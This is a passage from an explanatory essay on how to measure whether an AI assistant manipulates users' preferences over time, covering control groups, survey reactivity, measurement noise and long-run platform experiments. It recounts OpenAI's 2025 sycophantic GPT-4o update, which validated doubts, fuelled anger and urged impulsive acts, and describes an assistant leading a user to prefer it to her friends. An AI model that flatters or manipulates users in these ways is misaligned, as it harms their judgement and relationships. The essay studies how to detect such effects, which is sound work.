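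The overall figures are the same as before, but the share who moved towards AI now lies between 12.5% and 27.5%, rather than between 10% and 40%. The table also refutes the assumption that the assistant never puts anyone off. If the woman lives alone, the probability that the assistant changed her preference is between a third and two-thirds.

Most of the narrowing comes from the people who live with others, because nearly all of them prefer a friend in both conditions, so few can have changed. Subgroups help when they separate people whose answer is nearly certain from people who could give either answer. If both subgroups had shown the same 30% and 40%, the bounds would not have moved. The most useful split is probably by each person's answer to the same question before the trial, although asking it may itself have an effect.

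It would be a mistake to keep splitting the sample until the bounds are narrow, because with only ten people per arm in each subgroup, chance alone produces large differences. If 30% of people prefer AI in both conditions and the assistant has no effect, the exposed group will still show a stronger preference for AI in some subgroups and a weaker one in others. Adding up the apparent minimum effects would suggest that the assistant had moved at least 8% of people towards AI and at least 8% away. Using a few large subgroups, chosen in advance, is safer, but even these can be too small. In the X experiment, the shift seemed to come from Republicans and independents, with Democrats hardly affected, but Gauthier and colleagues say they had too few people to test such differences reliably.

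### Switching one person back and forth

In a crossover design, each person spends a month with the assistant and a month without it, in either order. The comparison works only if the first month has no lasting effect, so medical researchers use such designs for drugs whose effects wear off quickly.

Suppose the woman would score 3 out of 10 for confiding in an AI if she had never used one. A month with the assistant raises her score to 7, and after another month without it she is still at 6. The crossover estimates the effect as 7 − 6 = 1, but the true effect is 4. If she had started with the month without the assistant, the crossover would have given 7 − 3 = 4. The designer sees only one of these orders, so cannot tell a weak influence from a lasting one. When the assistant comes first, the longer an influence lasts, the weaker it looks, so this order is more likely to miss manipulation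 with lasting effects.

In the X experiment, for example, most participants were already using the algorithm. If the researchers had studied only those people, turning the algorithm off for seven weeks and comparing their views before and after, they would probably have concluded that it had no political effect.

In medical crossover trials, researchers wait between the two periods for the first treatment to wear off. If a shift in preference fades by 10% a month, 28% of it remains after a year, and it takes 29 months to fall below 5%. By then the person may have moved again or made up with her sister, which would make the two measurements differ for reasons unrelated to the assistant. If she lost a friendship because of the assistant, the effect may never wear off.

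Randomising the order across many people helps to detect whether the assistant's effect lasts after they stop using it. If people who had the assistant first score higher in their month without it than people who had not yet used it, the effect has persisted. But this compares groups, so it again gives an average. Crossover trials are better suited to reactions that pass quickly, such as how much someone enjoys a warm reply compared with a reserved one.

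### What a control group does license

Suppose a company gets the 30% and 40% results from a large, well-run trial. The claims it can make depend on what other assumptions it is willing to defend.

| Claim | What it needs besides random assignment |
|---|---|
| Having this assistant instead of the control condition raised the share who prefer AI by 10 points | Few dropouts |
| The assistant moved at least 10% of people towards AI | Few dropouts |
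| It moved exactly 10% towards AI | That it moved nobody away |
| It changed what people want | A measure that the assistant's knowledge of them can't affect |
| 30% would prefer AI if the assistant did not exist | No substitutes in the control group and no influence from other users |
| It changed this woman's preference | More than any control group can provide |

The first claim is enough for a penalty on group averages if the control group matches the chosen baseline. It is not enough for a penalty that adds up individual shifts, because the share of people who changed in the example could be from 10% to 70%, and the subgroup data only narrow that range to 15% to 45%.

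A control group that doesn't match the baseline can still test a preference-dynamics model. The designer runs the model on the actual control condition, including the mid-trial updates and the rival chatbots, and checks whether it predicts the control group's answers. The X experiment would be a demanding test. In the mere-exposure equation, preferences move a fixed fraction of the way towards whatever the feed shows. If each feed shows the same mix of content to old and new users, and people have had time to adjust to the feed they started with, switching the algorithm on and switching it off should have equal and opposite effects, but in the experiment they did not. A model in which people also keep the accounts they have followed could reproduce this asymmetry. If it did, the designer would have more reason to trust its prediction for people who had never seen the algorithm.

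## Does asking people about their preferences change them?

To check a model's prediction for a control group, a designer usually has to ask the group's members what they want, and asking may itself have an effect. Suppose a company asks the woman in the running example every month to rate, from 0 to 10, how willing she is to confide in an AI. Her answer rises from 3 in January to 5 in June. Her answer could have risen in four ways even if the assistant did not change her preferences.

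- The question changed her preference. She had never thought about it before, and thinking about it every month made her warm to the idea.
- The question changed her behaviour. It reminded her in a bad week that the assistant was there, so she used it more. She would still rather talk to a friend, but her answer now reflects her habits.
- The question changed how she answers later ones. She remembers what she said last time, or has learned which answers bring follow-up questions.
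- The words came to mean something else to her. In January she took "confide" to mean sharing secrets, and by June she takes it to include complaining about work.

Survey reactivity is any change in what people want, do or say that results from asking them questions. Survey researchers call it panel conditioning when it builds up over repeated interviews with the same people. Using the assistant every day may be enough to change what the words mean, even without a survey.

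If the monthly questions changed a user's preference, her answers are accurate, but she no longer resembles the unsurveyed users the model is supposed to describe. If they changed only her answers, she is still a typical user, but the company has measured her preference inaccurately.

### How much questions change behaviour

Most of the evidence is about behaviour. Psychologists use the term "question-behaviour effect" for the finding that asking people about an action changes how likely they are to do it. In the original 1980 study, 31% of people who predicted whether they would do something socially desirable later reported doing it, compared with 4% of people who made no prediction.

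Later studies found much smaller effects. Two meta-analyses pool these studies. *The question-behaviour effect* (Wilding, Conner and colleagues, 2016) covers a wider range of questions than *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015). The last column converts each effect to the 100-point preference scale from the holdout example, where the standard deviation was 25.

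| Tests included | Effect (standard deviations) | Equivalent in points |
|---|---|---|
| Wood, all 116 | 0.24 | 6.0 |
| Wood, corrected for unpublished studies | 0.15 | 3.8 |
| Wilding, all 94 | 0.14 | 3.5 |
| Wilding, corrected for unpublished studies | 0.08 | 2.0 |
| Wilding, 64 non-randomised studies | 0.20 | 5.0 |
| Wilding, 22 randomised trials | 0.07 | 1.8 |
| Wilding, 8 Solomon designs (explained below) | 0.02 (could be chance) | 0.5 |

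More carefully designed studies tended to find smaller effects. The randomised trials are probably the best guide, and an effect of 0.07 would raise a behaviour that 30% of people do to roughly 33%. That increase matters because the holdout was meant to detect errors of a single point. The effect is also larger than what platforms usually find when they test their own products. According to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), changes to a ranking algorithm typically move broad attitudes such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations.

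The effect varies a lot around the average. Three tests on flossing gave an effect of 0.61, while Wilding and colleagues found no significant effect on voting, health screening, condom use or drinking. Wood and colleagues found none on risky or undesirable behaviour in general. *Questioning behavioural intentions increases both healthy and unhealthy snacking in three studies*, by Wilding, Conner and colleagues, provides some evidence to the contrary, from laboratory studies with 302 people. Laboratory effects tend to be larger, though, averaging 0.33 in the 2016 review, against 0.05 for online studies. Online studies are closer to what a company would do, and their average effect could be due to chance.

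Part of the published effect also comes from who answers. In seven studies that reported results both ways, the effect was 0.42 among people who completed the questions and 0.08 among everyone the researchers tried to ask. People who return a questionnaire about giving blood are probably already keener to give blood. A company that measured reactivity by comparing users who answered its survey with users who ignored it would likewise count existing differences between the two groups as an effect of the survey.

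The effect at least extends beyond what people report. Wood and colleagues found it about as large when researchers measured behaviour objectively (0.25) as when they relied on people's own accounts (0.19).

Whether preferences change is much less clear. One explanation is that a question reminds people of an attitude they already have, making them more likely to act on it. They would then behave differently while wanting the same things as before. If so, a survey should make people who like confiding in an assistant do it more and people who dislike it do it less, and the two changes could cancel out in the average. Some studies of health behaviour found such opposite effects. But Wood and colleagues tested the main explanations across all their studies and found little support for any of them.

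Both reviews found that the effect shrinks as the time between the question and the behaviour grows, so it is less of a problem for a designer who asks once and follows up a year later than for one who asks every month.

### Surveying households more and less often

*Being surveyed can change later behavior and related parameter estimates* (Zwane, Zinman and colleagues, 2011) reports five field studies of the effect of ordinary household surveys. Economists randomly chose whom to survey, then used data other than people's own reports to see who used a related product. Surveys increased the use of water treatment or the take-up of medical insurance in all three studies of health products, but had no detectable effect on borrowing in the two studies of small loans, in Morocco and India.

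In one of the insurance studies, conducted in the Philippines, surveyed households were 25% more likely to sign up, even though the offer could come several months after the interview. Development Impact's *Sometimes a survey interview bequeaths more than the token gift of appreciation* notes that at most six of the interview's hundreds of questions were about insurance, and none asked what people intended to do. So a designer can't count on avoiding reactivity by hiding the important question among many others.

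Zwane and colleagues suggest that surveys draw people's attention to things they have been neglecting. This could explain the results for loans, since people who need to borrow are probably already thinking about it. Likewise, a question about an assistant may have little effect on someone who talks to one every evening. Surveying a holdout group is more worrying, because monthly questions about confiding in an AI might prompt people without the company's assistant to try a rival.

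In the Kenya study, researchers varied how often they interviewed households. Households interviewed every two weeks were much more likely to chlorinate their water than households interviewed twice a year. The frequent surveys also biased the researchers' estimate of how much a cleaner water source helped. This could happen because a cleaner source has less contamination left to prevent if the visits have already led families to chlorinate their water. The survey may therefore change the effect of the treatment as well as the families' behaviour.

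### The Solomon four-group design

The standard way to detect this problem is the Solomon four-group design. The company randomly decides who gets the assistant and, separately, who answers a survey beforehand. Everyone answers the survey at the end. Suppose the average scores, out of 100, for preferring to confide in an AI are as follows.

| | Assistant | No assistant | Effect of the assistant |
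|---|---|---|---|
| Surveyed beforehand | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Not surveyed beforehand | 44 | 38 | 6 |

Among people without the assistant, the early survey raises the final score from 38 to 40, so on its own it adds 2 points. Among people with the assistant, it adds 6. Let $S$ be 1 for people who took the early survey and $T$ be 1 for people with the assistant. The average final score is then

$$38 + 2S + 6T + 4ST.$$

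In an ordinary randomised trial, everyone takes the early survey, so $S$ is 1 in both groups. The designer compares 38 + 2 + 6 + 4 in the treated group with 38 + 2 in the control group and gets a difference of 10. The 2 cancels out because it is in both groups. The 4 remains because it arises only when someone has both taken the survey and used the assistant. More participants would make the estimate of 10 more precise but would not remove the 4.

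One reason for the extra 4 points could be that people who have just thought about whom they confide in pay more attention to how an assistant responds to their troubles. Ordinary users don't take the early survey, so for them the effect is 6. A preference-dynamics model that correctly predicts 6 would fail the trial, and one that predicts 10 would pass. (If the company plans to send every user the same survey, the survey is part of the product and 10 is the right answer.)

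The extra could also be negative. A survey that asks people whether they rely too much on AI might make them warier, so that a flattering assistant moves them by only 2 points instead of 6. The designer would then conclude that the assistant is nearly harmless, when that is true only for people the company has just warned. In a test of manipulation, this error is worse than overestimating the effect. The trials of chatbots surveyed people in every group, so they can't show whether their results include a positive or negative extra.

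The design is expensive because the extra is a difference between two differences, and each of the four averages adds noise. With the same chances of detection as in the holdout example, each group needs

$$n = \frac{4\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

people. With $\sigma = 25$, detecting an extra of 4 points takes 1,225 people in each group. Detecting an extra of 1 point takes 19,600 in each, or 78,400 altogether, four times as many as the ordinary trial needs to detect a 1-point effect of the assistant.

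This also makes the last row of the earlier table less reassuring. The eight Solomon studies put the effect of questions at 0.02, but the confidence interval runs from −0.13 to 0.17, and 0.17 would be over 4 points on the preference scale. The figure also measures the effect of asking, which corresponds to the 2 in the example, while a designer who runs a randomised trial needs to know about the effect that corresponds to the 4. The field study in Kenya is better evidence that this second effect can matter.

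### How noise can look like a change of mind

A designer can also mistake imprecise measurement for preference change. For half a century, psychologists used the free-choice experiment to study how choosing affects preferences. People rated a set of items, chose between two they had rated about the same, and rated everything again. The chosen item's rating usually rose and the rejected item's fell, and psychologists concluded that choosing had changed what people wanted.

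In 2010 Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out that this pattern would appear even if nobody's preferences ever changed. Suppose a woman's true liking is 6 for one poster and 4 for another, and each of her ratings is randomly 1 point too high or 1 point too low. The experimenter looks for posters that she rated equally, which here means both got a 5.

| | True liking | First rating | Choice | Second rating, on average |
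|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster A | 6 | 5 | Chosen | 6 |
| Poster B | 4 | 5 | Rejected | 4 |

She picks poster A because she has liked it more all along. When she rates the posters again, the errors are as likely to be up as down, so on average the ratings return to 6 and 4, a point higher than before for the chosen poster and a point lower for the rejected one. The choice only revealed a preference that the first ratings had missed, but it looks as though it moved the two posters apart by 2 points.

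The remedy is to have another group rate the items twice before choosing. The experimenter then sorts this group's ratings by the choice they make afterwards. In the example, their ratings of the chosen and rejected items also move apart by 2 points, and the choice can't be the cause because it hasn't happened yet. If the ratings move apart by 2.5 points among people who rate, choose and then rate again, the real effect of choosing is 0.5 points.

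Several researchers have since run corrected experiments. Enisman and colleagues pooled them in a 2021 meta-analysis and concluded that choosing does change preferences. So the criticism of the old evidence was right, but the psychologists' conclusion was still supported. Kanwal and Tran describe the change as most common when people's initial preferences are weak or uncertain. Someone who has never considered confiding in an AI probably has a weak or uncertain preference about it, and a survey that makes her choose between an AI and a friend might help form that preference.

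A company can easily repeat the original mistake with its own data. Suppose it surveys users in January, selects those who seem indifferent between the assistant and their friends, and surveys them again in June. Those who used the assistant more now prefer it more, so the company concludes that use creates a taste for it. But some of them already preferred it in January, and the first survey missed this. A preference-dynamics model fitted to these answers would overestimate how much using the assistant changes people. Randomly assigning people to use it avoids the problem. So does averaging several January answers to reduce noise, but the extra questions create more chances for reactivity.

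### What the words measure

A survey can also mislead without changing anyone's preferences, because small differences in wording produce different answers. Platform staff told Cunningham and colleagues that results often differ significantly depending on whether a survey asks users if a post angers them or if it would anger others. The same is true of asking whether people like a post and asking whether it is good for the world. Similarly, asking the woman with the assistant "Would you talk to an AI about a quarrel?" might suggest the opposite trend from asking her "Do you think people should talk to an AI about a quarrel?"

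The answer options matter as well. Platforms that use five-point scales find it hard to get any answer other than 4 or 5. "Worth your time" is such a low bar that the answers don't distinguish posts that are somewhat worth it from posts that are very much worth it. Suppose a model predicts that people will come to value an assistant much more over six months. If most of them gave it a 5 at the start, their answers can't rise, so the model will look wrong even if it is correct. YouTube has dealt with this by making nearly all the options positive, from "not good" and "good" up to "absolutely outstanding".

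A designer who can choose the wording also has many chances to pass. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can try out wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a controversial decision. A designer could likewise look for a question on which the model does well. If a worthless model has a 5% chance of passing on any one wording, and the designer tries 20 unrelated ones, it has a 64% chance of passing at least once. Wordings of the same question are related, so the real figure would be lower, but the designer should still register the exact wording along with the predictions. The designer can also easily give a random half of each group a second wording. If the assistant raises the score by 10 points with one wording and by 3 with the other, the result depends partly on the wording.

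None of this helps if the assistant changes what the scale means to people. In January the woman rates the support she gets from her sister at 8 out of 10. After six months with an assistant that is never tired and never changes the subject, she expects more of everyone and gives her sister a 6, though her sister is as supportive as before. The company takes the 2-point drop as evidence that the assistant has weakened the relationship. Random assignment doesn't remove this error, because only the people with the assistant have changed their standards.

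A designer can look for such changes by having people rate the same short description of someone else each time. Suppose it describes Maria, who phones a friend once a week and usually feels better afterwards. If the woman rates Maria's support at 7 in January and 5 in June, her standards have probably risen by about 2 points, which would explain her sister's lower score. This assumes that she judges Maria and herself by the same standard. Interpreting the result also takes judgement, because someone who now finds ordinary friendship disappointing has arguably changed in a way that the designer should care about.

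What people are willing to admit can change too. *Providing Safe Water* (Ahuja, Kremer and Zwane, 2010) reviews a study in Kenya in which households whose acquaintances had received free chlorine were more likely to say that they chlorinated their own water. Tests of the water showed a much smaller difference, which was usually not significant. The free chlorine had got people talking about the subject, and this seems to have changed their answers more than their use of chlorine. Similarly, if an assistant's users come to see confiding in an AI as normal, some may become more willing to say that they do it without doing it more.

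### Ways of asking less

The simplest remedy is to survey people only at the end. In the Solomon example, this gives 44 and 38, a difference of 6, which is the correct effect. But the holdout then needs 9,800 people per arm again instead of about 6,300, and the designer can't use first answers to check that the groups began alike or to narrow the bounds on how many individuals the assistant changed.

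If the designer wants to follow the change month by month, the company can draw a fresh random sample from each group for every wave and ask each person only once, so that nobody's earlier answers influence later ones. But differences between the people in each sample add noise, which a panel avoids by asking the same people each time. If a person's answers in two waves correlate at 0.6, fresh samples need 2.5 times as many people per wave as a panel to measure a change equally precisely. Fresh samples also can't show who changed, so they could not have shown that liking fell while wanting rose for 23% of participants in the four-week trial.

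A compromise is to keep a panel and add some newcomers to every wave. Suppose that in the fourth wave the panel averages 46 and the newcomers 42. The 4-point gap may reflect both panel conditioning, the effect of repeated questioning, and the loss of some original members. If a quarter of the original members dropped out and would have averaged 34, the full panel would have averaged 0.75 × 46 + 0.25 × 34 = 43, so only 1 of the 4 points comes from repeated questioning. The company doesn't know how the people who left would have answered, so it should at least check whether their first-wave answers differed from those of the people who stayed.

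Randomising how often people are surveyed shows directly whether frequency affects their answers. The company might ask some users every month, some every three months and some only at the end. If the final averages agree within the designer's chosen margin, the monthly answers are probably safe to use. If they don't, the trend across the three groups gives a rough idea of what less frequent questions would have shown. This is most useful as a pilot study, because otherwise the company might discover only after a year that the monthly survey had distorted the whole trial. Development Impact suggests a cheaper option, which is to survey more people less often.

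All these designs are limited because even someone asked only at the end has to answer once. If she works out her preference at that moment, there is no earlier preference to compare her answer with.

Passive measures, such as logs or administrative records, collect data without asking people about their preferences. They are the best way to find out whether a survey has changed what people do, because the company can compare the logs of surveyed and unsurveyed users. But they are a poor substitute for survey answers. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its models for predicting survey answers about particular posts, which use data on users, content and engagement, typically reach a correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers. The predictions account for only about 4% of the variation in those answers. A holdout group without the assistant also has no conversations to log,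 so the company would have to monitor people's use of other chatbots or their calls to friends. That would require their consent, and people who know their calls are being counted may make more of them.

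## Can a prediction about years be tested in time?

Even a designer with the right control group and a question that doesn't influence the people asked has to wait for the answers. If a model predicts how people will feel about confiding in an AI in three years, a direct test takes three years. By then the company will have released several new assistants, and the result may no longer apply. A shorter test is enough only if the effect appears early.

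### What two weeks reveal about two months

The best evidence for short tests comes from Netflix. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, re-examined 200 tests of personalisation algorithms, with 1,098 treatment arms in total. For each arm, they used the first 14 days of an outcome to predict its average over 63 days. They then compared the verdict from this prediction (better than the control, worse, or no clear difference) with the verdict from the full 63 days. The verdicts matched about 95% of the time.

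Much of that agreement is easy to get. About 79% of the arms showed no clear difference after 63 days, so always giving that verdict would have been right 79% of the time. The 63-day average also includes the 14 days used to predict it. The 95% figure looks slightly too high, because the two-week method found no clear difference in about 86.5% of arms. The two verdicts must therefore have differed in at least about 7.5% of arms, so agreement can be at most about 92.5%.

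The figures for launches are more informative. Of the arms that the two-week method would have launched, 79% were also clear improvements after two months, and none was clearly harmful. But the method found only 65% of the clear improvements. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a company could make up for the missed ones by running about 53% more tests, which is feasible when each test takes two weeks instead of nine. Running more tests would not solve the same problem for a designer looking for manipulation, because if a short test misses a third of manipulative policies, people are still exposed to the ones it missed.

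An anti-manipulation penalty also requires an estimate of an effect's size, and the Netflix results on predicting size are mixed. The gap between the predicted and measured effects averaged close to zero, but large errors were more common than they would be under a normal distribution.

Two months is also a long way from three years. Participants in the 2026 workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe said that when a social media platform changes its ranking, the effect on daily users takes about a month to reach half its final size. If an effect approaches its final size exponentially with a half-life of $h$ months, the share present after $t$ months is

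$$1 - 2^{-t/h}.$$

With a half-life of one month, 76% of the effect is present after 63 days, so the Netflix comparison would capture most of it. With a half-life of six months, only 21% is present. The verdicts at two weeks and two months could then agree perfectly even though most of the effect had not yet appeared at either point.

Most participants did not think effects often change sign. Microsoft's experimenters could not find an experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. Participants added that published work probably overstates reversals because they are more interesting. That is plausible, but Sigerson and colleagues also say that systematic public evidence is scarce. A company that stops a test after two weeks never finds out what the sign would have been after two years.

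### Effects that grew, shrank or reversed

Some companies have kept tests running and published the results. The first two cases in the table come from Cunningham and colleagues, and the Pinterest case comes from Sigerson and colleagues. *Analytics at Meta* (2023) quotes a post by Meta's analysts that describes the notification test. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports Pandora's experiment with ads.

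| Change | Early effect on use | Later effect on use |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook ranked posts with fewer quality controls (internal report, 2019) | Impressions up about 0.4% after 1 month | Overall activity lower after 2 years |
| YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos (reported 2017) | Watch time down 0.5% after 3 weeks | Watch time above the holdout's after 3 months |
| Facebook sent fewer notifications (reported 2022) | Down at first | Up after a year |
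| Pandora played more ads (2014–2016) | Hours down about 0.02% for each 1% more ads | Hours down 0.07% for each 1% more ads |
| Pinterest added badges (reported 2015) | Daily users up 7% | Daily users up 2.5% |

The evidence for the reversals is weaker than it looks in the table. Facebook's two-year result and YouTube's three-month result both come from books, and neither workshop paper gives the size of the later effect. Still, three reversals on two platforms are enough to show that the sign of an effect measured after a month can be wrong.

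A simple way to explain such a reversal is that a change has two effects that work at different speeds. Clickbait gets more clicks at once, and people slowly tire of a feed full of it. If $a$ is the immediate gain, $b$ the eventual loss and $\tau$ the time the loss takes to build up, the effect after $t$ months is

$$E(t) = a - b\,\big(1 - e^{-t/\tau}\big).$$

With $a = 0.5\%$, $b = 1\%$ and $\tau = 10$ months, activity is up 0.4% after one month, as at Facebook, and down 0.4% after two years. Only the first figure matches a published one. After six months the effect is +0.05%, so a company that ended its test then would probably conclude that the quality controls made no difference. A model of preference or habit in which everything changes at the same speed can't produce this pattern.

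In Pandora's experiment, which is much better documented, nine groups of about 1.8 million listeners each heard different numbers of ads. The differences between groups widened for a year and mostly settled after 12 to 15 months. Goli and colleagues conclude that a test of a month or two could have underestimated the final effect by a factor of three. In a later Pandora experiment with more than seven million users, *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* found that the effect on listening again took over a year to settle, but the effect on paid subscriptions settled in less than six months. The same change can affect two outcomes at very different speeds, so preferences may not settle when use does.

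All these cases measure use rather than preference. When Bing deliberately made its search results worse, people at first worked harder to refine their queries, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often. They may only have learned what to expect, like the Google users who stopped clicking on ads.

Manipulation also might not produce these reversals, so a designer who waits for use to fall may wait indefinitely. People disappointed by a bad feed eventually leave. But an assistant that has led a woman to prefer it to her friends gives her less reason to leave, so her use could stay high for years.

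The cases still help decide where to run long tests. Workshop participants said reversals were more common with changes to content quality, pricing, and games that take more money from players and later lose them. Flattery seems closest to the content-quality changes, since it also makes a product more appealing now and perhaps worse later.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

A short test with users has already failed to detect flattery in a model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT validate people's doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. The company had given the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users. The rollout finished on 25 April 2025, and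 the company began to reverse it on 28 April.

The small test seems to have failed because it measured ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, all of which flattery can improve. A year of the same measurements might have made the update look even better. The company's first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (2025)*, could be read as an argument for longer tests, since it said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve. But two days of monitoring after the rollout were enough to reveal the problem.

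OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal, so it was judging the update partly by a measure it had trained the update to improve. It had no pre-launch evaluation for sycophancy. It announced improvements that include such an evaluation and more weight for testers' impressions, but it did not mention longer trials.

Most people had the update for only a few days, so the episode provides no evidence about how a year of it would have affected their preferences.

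### When the assistant changes before the trial ends

Ordinary updates end experiments too. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The model will leave ChatGPT on 14 October, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex*. A one-year trial that began at its release would lose the assistant about halfway through. OpenAI (2026) also announced that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 would leave ChatGPT in February, and the company lists GPT-5.1 as retired in March.

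GPT-4o was in ChatGPT from May 2024 to February 2026, with one interruption. That is about as long as Pandora's experiment, but it was hardly the same assistant throughout, because OpenAI released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in the first year alone.

People can't keep the same assistant by staying in the same conversation. When GPT-4.5 left ChatGPT in June 2026, existing conversations could continue with GPT-5.5, according to OpenAI's *Legacy model access for Enterprise and Edu users*. A trial participant's chat log might therefore look continuous even though the treatment had changed.

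A long trial is still possible because GPT-5.5 will remain available to developers through OpenAI's API. Researchers could build a simple chat app and keep a group of participants on GPT-5.5. But the results would apply to an assistant that ChatGPT users could no longer choose.

Moving participants to a new model can itself affect their survey answers. Quartz (2026) reports that users petitioned for GPT-4o's return, and that some had called it a best friend. A survey in the week after its removal might measure grief or annoyance as well as the preference people had while using it. The last survey in the four-week chatbot trial may have had the same problem.

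A product can also change during the follow-up to an experiment. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection (2020)* followed people for two and a half months after a Spotify experiment with personalised podcast recommendations. The effects shrank quickly after the experiment ended, which suggests that a short exposure did not change people's listening habits for long. But during the follow-up, Spotify briefly removed the row of recommendations from the app, then tested how prominently to show podcasts, and finally gave all users the more prominent version. These changes make it hard to say how the groups would have behaved if the app had stayed the same.

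Some people also leave before the study ends. Only 41% of the listeners in Pandora's main analysis listened at all in the final month. Their listening can still be analyzed, because someone who has left counts as zero hours. But no such number can replace a missing preference, so the designer has to find the people who left and ask them. Goli and colleagues warn that the listeners who most dislike ads may leave first. The resulting bias was probably small, because a second analysis with a different sample gave nearly the same effect on total hours.

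Pandora kept adding new listeners to every group, so the final average combined people who had heard the altered ads for 21 months with people who had just joined. That average suits a company forecasting total listening, but a designer testing a prediction about 21 months of exposure has to analyse the original members separately.

Even the same people may start using a product differently. OpenAI said in 2025 that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier. A model fitted to their earlier use could have predicted their preferences well at the time and still have contained little information about what happens when people confide in an assistant.

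### Getting part of the answer sooner

A company can start a new randomised group with each major version of its assistant and keep following the old groups. Suppose the 2024 group was 4 points more willing than its holdout to confide in an AI after one year, and 7 points after three. If the 2026 group also shows a 4-point gap after one year, it is reasonable to expect a gap of about 7 after three. If its one-year gap is 6 points, the company can't tell whether the three-year gap will be 7, 10.5 (the same proportional growth) or something else. The company has to wait three years for the first three-year result, but after that it can check every year whether the old result seems to apply to new users.

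Registering predictions for several dates can expose a bad model long before the last date. In the table, both models predict a shift of about one point on the 100-point scale in the first month, but one predicts that the shift will level off at 3 points and the other at 12.

| Months | Levels off at 3 | Levels off at 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| 6 | 2.6 | 4.7 |
| 12 | 2.9 | 7.6 |
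| 24 | 3.0 | 10.4 |

With 9,800 people per arm, the measured shift is accurate to about 0.7 points. The models are indistinguishable after one month but easy to tell apart after six, so the company can reject one of them a year and a half early. Passing at six months is weaker evidence for a model than failing is against it, because a slower process could still become dominant later, as seems to have happened with Facebook's quality controls.

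A registered number is no longer a fair test of a model if the assistant changes. Suppose a correct model says that each month a person's preferred level of warmth moves a tenth of the remaining distance towards the assistant's warmth. Someone who starts at 3 out of 10 and uses an assistant with a warmth of 8 will reach 6.6 after a year. If the company switches her after six months to an assistant with a warmth of 2, she will end the year at 3.8. The registered prediction of 6.6 then fails even though the model is right. Registering the model as fixed code would be better, because it could then be run on the versions of the assistant each person actually had, as with a cumulative holdback.

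Advance predictions are rare even in good long experiments. Reiley (2018), in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Advertising*, registered Pandora's experiment two years after it ended. The registration therefore can't show whether anyone expected the effect to triple, though its lateness doesn't weaken the comparison between the groups. Meta's analysts say they kept the notification test running on a hunch that more satisfied users would come back, but their account in *Analytics at Meta* dates from after the hunch had proved correct.

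The designer can use old data to test the model without waiting, by fitting it to records up to the end of 2023, predicting preferences at the end of 2025 and comparing the predictions with what people said. Repeating this with later cut-off dates shows how quickly the predictions get worse as the product changes. Netflix uses past experiments in a related way to choose between rules for launching products. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments (2025)* estimated what Netflix would have gained on its main metric by using a new short-run measure instead of the old one to make decisions on 123 past tests. The new measure did better, and Netflix adopted it.

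For preferences, this approach needs old records of people's answers as well as their clicks, and few companies will have them. Because the designer may already know how 2025 turned out, someone else should hold back the last year of data. Like long holdouts, old data rarely include strongly manipulative policies.

Results stay useful longer if they are about a feature that many products share. Pandora's nine groups had different combinations of ad breaks per hour and ads per break, but listening depended almost entirely on the total number of ads per hour. Each extra ad per hour reduced listening by about 2.1%, and the relationship was nearly linear. Pandora could therefore have predicted the effect of a new combination within the tested range without running another 21-month experiment.

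The equivalent for an assistant would be a model whose inputs are the assistant's warmth, how often it agrees and how much it remembers. Each new version of the assistant would then test the same model again. A long trial on a retired assistant would also keep some of its value, because it would show how long a shift caused by warmth takes to settle. To check that this still holds for the new assistant, the company could vary its warmth for a month and compare the result with the first month of the old trial.

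This approach can fail because features can interact. OpenAI reported that the changes in its April 2025 update, including better use of feedback and memory, had looked beneficial when it tested them individually. Its early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. A designer who has measured the effects of warmth, agreement and memory separately could be similarly wrong about an assistant that combines them.
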